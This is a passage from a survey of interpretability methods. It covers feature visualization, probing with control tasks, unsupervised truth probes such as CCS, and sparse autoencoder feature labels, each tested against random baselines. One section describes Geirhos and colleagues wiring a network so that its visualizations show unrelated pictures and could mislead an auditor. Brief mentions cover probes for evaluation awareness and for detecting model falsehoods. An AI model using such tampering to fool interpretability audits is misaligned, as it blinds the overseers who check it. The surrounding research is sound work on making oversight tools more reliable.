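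So single units have some special status, at least in that layer, and it seems to come from training. In the same network, detectors for objects and parts began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps. But rotation compares units only with random directions, and other directions may be better than both. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped the activations of an image classifier into clusters and used the cluster centres as directions. By an automatic measure of visual similarity, the top images for these directions resembled one another more than the top images for single neurons did. They also found a gap when they repeated the analysis on untrained networks, so the advantage of their directions over neurons is not by itself evidence of anything the network learned.

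### Networks that produce false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a unit's visualization could be completely unrelated to how the unit behaves on photographs. They took Inception V1, another ImageNet classifier, and built a new unit A from two existing ones: F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. They also trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a very large constant k, the wiring amounts to

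B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C.

On a photograph, E is 1, which forces B to zero and leaves A equal to F. On a synthetic image, E is 0 and A equals D. The new unit, A, therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximization gives a picture of a donut. E distinguished photographs from synthetic images correctly 99.49% of the time. This is easy to do because a visualization starts as noise and is recognizably synthetic at every step.

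Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that they could shuffle the generated pictures among the units in its last layer, or replace them with an image of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa. They did this for every unit in the layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second trick needs no classifier and relies on the fact that activation maximization usually pushes a unit far beyond the level it reaches on real images. For example, one of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's visualizations reached an activation of 10.6 for a feature that peaks at 3 to 4 in normal use. Geirhos and colleagues added units to ResNet-50 that stay inactive at normal levels and switch on above them. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

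Both tricks require someone to alter the network, which Geirhos and colleagues admit may rarely happen. Such tampering would matter if a regulator used visualizations to audit a company's model. But the researchers mainly wanted to show that a network can process synthetic and natural images along separate paths, and they then tested whether an ordinary network does this.

The test fed a visualization generated for each class of an unaltered Inception V1 back into the network and measured, at every layer, how well its activations correlated with those of photographs of the same class. A score of 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored about 0, meaning that the activations for a synthetic cat were no more like those for a photograph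 of a cat than the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. The score rose only in the last third, where some rise is expected because the optimizer was maximizing a unit in the last layer.

Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a visualization can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. A difference in the middle layers is a more serious problem, because *Feature Visualization* had described units there as responding to parts of objects. The result covers the class units of one network and one visualization method. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the test for new methods.

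They also proved, with the help of Blair Bilodeau, who worked on the impossibility theorem for heat maps, limits on how well such images let a user predict a unit's activation. Suppose a user knows the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activation, and knows both values. Real visualizations provide less, since they only approximate these images. If the user always guesses the midpoint of the two values for a new image, the error is at most half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network or that its response never falls as the inputs rise.

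Suppose two units each take a single input between 0 and 1. The first stays near 0 until the input is almost 1, then rises sharply. The second rises sharply at once and stays near 1. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so their visualizations are identical, but at an input of 0.5 the first unit's response is near 0 and the second's is near 1. The user cannot even tell from the visualizations whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees about the response are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one input. Guarantees about which extreme is closer are also possible for functions that the user knows to change slowly.

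The theorem is about the worst case. Real units may behave much more predictably, and people use their own knowledge of what objects look like to interpret the images. Experiments are needed to determine whether visualizations help in practice.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit of Inception V1 and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people who saw no reference images did about that well. With synthetic reference images, ten participants were right 82% of the time, so the visualizations were informative. With natural photographs from the dataset, which the researchers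 had meant only as a baseline, accuracy was 92% and correct answers came almost four seconds faster.

In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap widened to 72% versus 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. Units picked by hand for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones, which counts against the suspicion that published examples are misleadingly good.

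Natural reference images may have an advantage when the test images are natural too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how networks treat natural images. Supporters of synthetic images had also claimed that these images isolate the cause of a response. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone might not reveal which of the two a unit responds to.

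Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked people which version would activate the unit more. People who had first seen synthetic images for the unit were right 68% of the time. Those who had seen photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images were right 66% to 67% of the time. People who had seen no such images were right 60% of the time, probably because the version that leaves the main object visible is often a good guess. Synthetic images improved accuracy by about eight percentage points over seeing no images, but had no clear advantage over ordinary photographs.

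These studies used a single network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units from nine networks, including vision transformers. Natural images were more helpful than synthetic ones for all nine, with accuracies of around 80%. For two of the networks, they also made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped almost to chance with synthetic images and also fell sharply with natural ones, so people learned little about a unit's ordinary behaviour even from good examples.

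The task later failed a negative control. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reran it for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give almost no information about what it responds to. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer. They could still see the images that activated the unit least, so they could rule out one of the two answers without knowing what the unit responds to. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants had said that such images were important to their decisions.

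This changes the comparison between ResNet-50 and the transformer. ResNet-50 had looked easier to interpret, by 83% to 80%, but the transformer scored 27 points above its own baseline and ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own. The 82% for synthetic images also becomes hard to interpret. A condition in which Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones may be a better guide. Accuracy in that condition was about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a natural one.

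### Recent work on transformers and learned features

Newer methods aim mostly at clearer pictures from deeper networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which fixes the amount of coarse and fine detail in the picture and optimizes only its arrangement. The 2025 thesis *Sparks of Explainability* uses MACO on vision transformers to visualize classes, intermediate layers and directions that stand for concepts, partly to reduce the risk of confirmation bias when people interpret a concept. MACO could reduce that risk only if random directions gave noticeably worse pictures. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match the features of the generated image to the distribution of features in real images. A method like this might do better on Geirhos and colleagues' test because it discourages activations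 that real images never produce, but more recognizable pictures are not evidence that it would.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They took features from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps of where it was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, while others described the feature in words. Median click scores ranged from 71 to 86, where chance was 50, so people had learned something about the features. However, the design does not show how much of this came from the synthetic image and how much from the photographs.

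Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a widely used transformer trained without labels, but those features had the lowest click scores of the six models, and people's descriptions of them agreed least.

Natural examples also have limits. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found that for closely related categories, the top images and the highlighted regions within them could not show what a sparse autoencoder feature represents. They instead raise or lower the feature inside the network, decode the altered activations into images and compare the results. The viewer sees what changes with the feature while the rest of the image stays much the same. But the decoder has learned what images look like, so it might also turn a change along a random direction into a recognizable difference.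 This approach therefore needs the random-direction control as much as the older ones do.

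## Classifiers trained to find a concept inside a network

A feature visualization shows what a given neuron or direction responds to. In probing, a researcher instead picks a concept, such as "noun" or "true statement", and trains a small classifier, the probe, to detect it in a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the researcher usually concludes that the model represents the concept.

Most probes are linear and work like this:

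1. Collect inputs and label each one 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. Run the model on each input x and record its activation φ(x) at one layer.
3. Find a list of weights w and a constant b so that σ(w · φ(x) + b) comes as close as possible to the labels. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on inputs that it did not see in training.

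Step 3 returns a direction w for any labels, however arbitrary. Step 4 catches some arbitrary labels, because a probe that has only fitted noise will do no better than guessing on new inputs. But a probe can do well on new inputs without the model having learned the concept. The probe may have learned the task itself, using the activations only to recognize which word it was given. Or the label may be obvious from the input, as when a film review contains the word "dreadful".

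### Random labels for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained a probe on ELMo, an early language model, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

The control task assigns a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and uses that tag wherever the word appears. "Cat" might always be tagged as an adverb and "the" as a verb. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag, and its accuracy shows how well it can memorize.

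Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A larger probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, got 97.3% and 92.8% right, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one memorizes so well that its score is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this larger kind did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

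Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy on real tags at 97.2% but lowered accuracy on random tags to 80.6%. Dropout, the usual way to limit a probe, did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer got 96.6% of the real tags right. The same probe got 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input, so training seemed to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Individual words are harder to recognize from ELMo's second layer, so the probe there must have relied more on something else, presumably grammatical information ELMo had computed from context.

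Other researchers agreed that probes need a baseline but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same tag in every sentence, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to such a task is a lookup table, so the task is a poor match for real grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for accuracy on random tags. Its method, which uses a trained prompt to make the language model do the tagging, scored 74.48% on them. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

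*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of by its accuracy. Memorized labels take many bits to send, so this measure penalizes memorizing without anyone tuning the probe's size.

Selectivity remains a standard baseline, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as one. Newer studies often adapt the random labels to test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled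 the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Probes trained on real labels can clearly outperform control probes trained on shuffled labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on small models trained on formal puzzles reached almost 100% on two of three tasks, while the shuffled-label controls stayed within about 0.2 points of their baselines. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if it beats shuffled-label probes significantly and by at least 5%.

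Some baselines are much easier to beat. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares its probes, which are meant to detect whether a model is being tested, with random directions. The random directions scored about 0.5 at every layer of six models. But they were not fitted to any data, so a trained probe could beat them by detecting a difference in topic between the two sets of prompts rather than awareness of a test. A text-only baseline is a better check for this. For probes that detect unsafe prompts, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained the same kind of classifier on counts of words and letter sequences instead of activations.

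*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) found a related problem in studies of whether a model's activations reveal more about its uncertainty than its outputs do. A probe that used the activations could appear to do better even when the labels were constructed so that the activations could add no information.

### A concept vector from any set of photographs

A probe can show that information about a concept is present, but not that the network uses it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", to find out whether a concept affects an image classifier's decisions. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra":

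1. Collect photographs of striped things (30 can be enough) and a batch of random photographs.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
3. For each zebra photograph x, compute S(x) = ∇h(φ(x)) · v, where h gives the zebra score as a function of the activation. If S(x) is positive, moving the activation slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score.
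4. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Step 2 also returns a vector if the "concept" photographs are random. Kim and colleagues point this out and add a significance test. They train the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random photographs. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the vector is unrelated to the class. They halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests and report only concepts that pass.

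However, the concept photographs stay the same in all 500 runs. If the concept were 30 random photographs that happened to show a lot of grass, every run could pick up the grass, and the scores could consistently differ from 0.5. A stricter control would also replace the concept photographs with random ones many times, to measure how extreme the score for a meaningless concept can be.

Kim and colleagues also used activation maximization to generate images from their vectors, and the images seemed to show the right concepts. But random directions often produce interpretable images too, which weakens this evidence.

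### Comparing probes with 100 random networks

The controls so far mostly change the labels or the examples, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes three probing experiments that change the network instead. Each uses the randomization test explained earlier to compare a trained language model with 100 randomized versions of it.

One experiment used linear probes to classify 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The probes for each layer of BERT used that layer's activations, averaged over the words in each sentence. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend.

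The researchers also probed BERT for parts of speech, using 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers did significantly better than the random networks, and their advantage over those networks was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always gives the most common tag.

In the last experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, as it processed the places' names. An earlier study had used this task to look for signs that language models contain a model of the world. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. The random versions of Pythia had random layers but kept its trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model looks up for each piece of text before its layers process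 it.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so much of the geographic information was present before the first layer. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. In the final layers, the trained model's R² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random models, which is strong evidence that Pythia's layers add something.

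A random network's activations still preserve much of its input, including words such as "dreadful" that reveal a review's sentiment. Comparing a classifier's accuracy with guessing therefore tests only whether the activations contain the information, as they do in almost any network that preserves its input. Comparing it with accuracy on random networks tests whether training made the information easier to read. The difference may not matter for sorting film reviews, but a claim that BERT has developed a representation of sentiment needs the second comparison.

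The baseline also depends on which parts of the network are random. The random versions of Pythia kept the embeddings it had learned from text, so the test counted none of the 0.45 as an effect of training. If the embeddings had also been random, the baseline would probably have been much lower.

If a probe does no better on a trained network than on random ones, the information may still be in the trained network. BERT's early and late layers, for example, contain information about parts of speech, though much of it comes from the words themselves. A test with 1,000 sentences might also miss a small advantage for the trained network on sentiment.

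*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that a target which cannot be read directly from the words would make a useful contrast. *Inside the Loop* (2026) provides one. Its models had to follow a chain of several hops through a scrambled list, computing where each hop led. Probes on an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance, so when the same kind of probe worked on a trained model, the signal must have come from the trained weights.

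### Looking for truth without labels

Labels for truth probes are also hard to get. Researchers want to detect when a model outputs something that its own activations represent as false, including on questions that people cannot answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces the labels with the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

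1. Turn each yes-no question q into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Record the activation for each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true. The training minimizes the average over all questions of

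L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

4. Answer "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

The consistency term, the squared bracket, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the loss also has a confidence term, which pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe using whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

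On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the accuracy of CCS on that model. They argued that few features other than truth were likely to satisfy the consistency conditions.

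### Why any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. Take any such feature h, for example whether the question mentions an animal, with h(q) = 1 if it does and h(q) = 0 if it does not. Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence term is min{h, 1 − h}², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer is [h + (1 − (1 − h))] / 2 = h. This probe answers "yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to all the others, yet it has the same loss as a probe that gets every question right.

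A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for probes with any loss. Suppose g is any other set of answers to the questions a trained probe has answered. A new probe that gives the answers in g can be made by replacing p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with 1 − p(x⁻) on each question where the trained probe disagrees with g. On those questions, the bracket in the consistency term changes from p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1 to 1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻). Its square, and so the consistency term, stays the same.

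They used a corrected confidence term, the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which the replacement also leaves unchanged. The original version rewards values near 0 but not near 1, so a probe that has to give every text the same probability does better with 0.4 than with 0.5, for no good reason.

The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. CCS uses a linear probe, which cannot express every feature. To express a feature, the probe needs a direction along which the "Yes" and "No" texts fall on opposite sides and swap sides depending on the feature. If several features meet this condition, which one the probe learns depends on details such as the prompt, the model and the training procedure. It may learn truth, but the loss does not ensure this.

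### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features CCS finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, prompts containing film reviews, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They tested two other methods that use contrast pairs without labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between the paired activations vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters.

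With the extra words, all three methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by whether they contained "Banana" or "Shed". Of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, a substantial number sorted the reviews this way with 100% accuracy. A classifier trained on the correct labels still worked well, so the network still contained information about whether a review was positive or negative.

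In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and stated her opinion of each one. The researchers chose these opinions at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected something simpler, such as whether Alice's word matched the last word of the prompt.

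In another experiment, the prompt included examples in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it never stated her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers she would give about companies, but remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

The effect varied between models. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words, and Alice's opinion had a clear effect only when the prompt repeated it several times.

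Some problems appeared even without a planted feature. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy with Chinchilla rose when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally, though that instruction should not change what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA does not use the consistency rule, so the results of CCS probably depend mostly on the contrast pairs.

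### Attempts to repair the search

Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubted this because representing the beliefs of many different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs can be consistent.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a method meant to remove distracting features before the search begins. The method averages the two activations in each contrast pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and normalizes each group separately. Prompts ending in "Banana" and "Shed" should land in different groups, so normalizing should remove the difference between them. The method relies on the groups reflecting the distracting features but not truth.

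*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm with stricter requirements for labels than CCS. It looks for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers gave it an impossible task, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than guessing, as it should, since the model had no way to know this preference. But a user without the correct labels would not have known that it had failed.

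Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and several other methods under harder conditions, and none was reliable. Adding to the prompt for a maths problem that a character agreed with one of two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. When the question in the prompt was whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Trying a version of cluster normalization did not change the researchers' overall conclusions.

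Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the value judgements. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC of over 0.8. Yet for every method without full labels, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in the scores. Equal confidence on both kinds of statement would give 50%, so the scores gave almost no indication that half of the statements had no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues concede that this mixture is unrealistic, and that some methods simply separated the two datasets.

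### Truth probes trained with labels

Labels remove the ambiguity in the CCS loss, but a labelled dataset can also contain a shortcut. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Probes from layer 4 onwards classified new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. But on statements with "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

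These probes may simply have detected whether the city and the country belong together, which matches the truth only when the sentence has no "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence. A shuffled-label control would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut predicts the labels in the original dataset.

Even a probe from a deeper layer, trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained usable information about the answer. Adding "Is the following correct?" to the prompt also changed the probe's direction, and for simple facts the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to about 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

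*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why truth probes failed in these cases but generalized well in other studies. It finds that a model can have both a general truth direction and separate directions for particular domains, so how widely a probe generalizes depends on which of these it has learned. The general directions are useful for detecting falsehoods across domains, but the domain-specific ones work better for changing a model's behavior.

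## Sparse autoencoder features and their automatic labels

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into thousands of features, and a language model then writes a label for each one. Researchers use the labelled features to choose directions for changing the model's behaviour and to search for unexpected concepts in it. A probe can't be used for that search because it can find only a concept that someone thought to look for.

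### How activations become features

The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent far more concepts than a layer has numbers by giving each concept its own direction. A piece of text involves only a few of these concepts, so its activation should be a sum of a few directions from a very long list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to learn the list:

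1. Run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activation x at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word).
2. The encoder turns x into a list z with one number per feature, z = f(W_enc x + b_enc). The function f sets most of these numbers to zero. The features whose numbers stay above zero are active.
3. The decoder has a direction d_i for each feature i and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + b_dec.
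4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + …). The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once.

Some versions replace the second term with a hard limit. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the k highest numbers for each token. The dictionary of features can be very large. One common choice is 73,728 features for a layer of Gemma-2-2B that holds 2,304 numbers per token.

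Training a sparse autoencoder produces a full dictionary of features for any activations, because the loss does not measure whether a feature means anything or whether the language model learned it.

### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can study 73,728 features by hand, so researchers automate the work:

1. Collect the passages on which a feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model what the active tokens have in common. Its reply is the label.
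3. Give the label and some new passages to a language model, ask it to predict where the feature is active, and compare its predictions with the truth.

In the original version of step 3, called simulation, the model predicts a value for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. EleutherAI, a research group, describes two tests that need less compute. In detection, the model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

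Step 2 returns a label for any set of passages. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) labelled features from a model that received noise instead of words. One label listed articles, conjunctions, prepositions, nouns and adjectives, with the note that "no specific part of speech" stood out. It scored 0.497 on fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5. So the score can expose an empty label, but a high score may not mean the model has learned anything.

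### Trained and random transformers

Heap and colleagues tested this on five Pythia language models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations of each normal model and of four altered versions:

- Fully re-randomized: every weight is a new random number, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it replaces.
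- Re-randomized except for the embeddings: the model keeps its trained embeddings and the matrix that turns its final activations into predictions.
- Step 0: the weights are those the model had before its training began.
- Noise control: the weights are the trained ones, but each token's embedding is fresh random noise every time the token appears.

Heap and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label and score 100 random features from each autoencoder. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. On standard measures of reconstruction, the random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control. The random versions scored relatively low on the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They repeated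 the comparison with several random seeds only for the smallest model.

The high scores seem to come from features that detect a single word, which are easy to label and which a network can have without any training. Even in a fully random model, the word "tasks" has the same embedding each time it appears, so it leaves a recognizable trace in the activations. The scores collapse only in the noise control, which breaks this link between the word and the activations.

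Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text has a sparse structure and random layers preserve it. If an activation is x = Dz plus noise, where z is sparse, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus altered noise, which keeps the same sparse z but with new directions. The second is that random networks add sparse structure of their own. When they passed word vectors through a small random network, an autoencoder could reconstruct the outputs more accurately than the inputs with equally sparse features, and the same was true of Gaussian noise. They found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more.

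### A measure of abstractness

They had expected the two kinds of model to have different features, with mostly single words in the random ones and more abstract concepts in the trained ones. To check, they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top passages, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t.

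It is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and grows as the activity spreads.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. Two randomly chosen features from the first layer of the largest model had entropies of 0.009 and 0.050, and two from layer 24 had entropies of 0.738 and 0.448. In the random models, entropy tended to stay low, so later layers did not produce more complex features.

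Measuring entropy also helps identify some labels that make a feature sound more abstract than it is. One feature of a fully random model activated on the token "Stark" in all three of the top passages printed, which mentioned Starkville, Tony Stark and a firm called Stark Raving Solutions. But its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone does not make a feature abstract. The interesting features have both high entropy and a high score, meaning that they respond to many different words and a label still predicts where they will respond. The trained model had some features like this, but in the random models, features with higher entropy generally had worse labels. Heap and colleagues treat the entropy measure as a proof of concept.

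### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained the autoencoder normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained language model and held part of the autoencoder at or near random values.

The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of detecting a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single best feature. Guessing would give 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers transferred feature values from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

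| Autoencoder | What stays random | Reconstruction | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each feature's direction stays close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Each feature's direction | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern each feature responds to, apart from its threshold | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

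In the interpretability test, a language model used each feature's label to sort 100 passages by whether the feature was active on them. The fully trained autoencoder had an average score of 0.90, and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match full training, but their headline figures use the best baseline for each score, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing. No single baseline in the table matches full training on every score. Across three layers of two language models, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

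Even an edit that does nothing would get a causal-editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone. On Llama-3-8B, one fully trained autoencoder scored 0.527, and a frozen version that reproduced none of the variation in the activations scored 0.485.

The baselines also differ in how random their features are. A label describes when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder can still learn a good encoder, so its features with good labels are not random. The frozen encoder is a stricter test of labels because each of its features responds to a random direction, much as in the older random-direction controls for neurons. Its labels were clearly worse on average, though some were still good.

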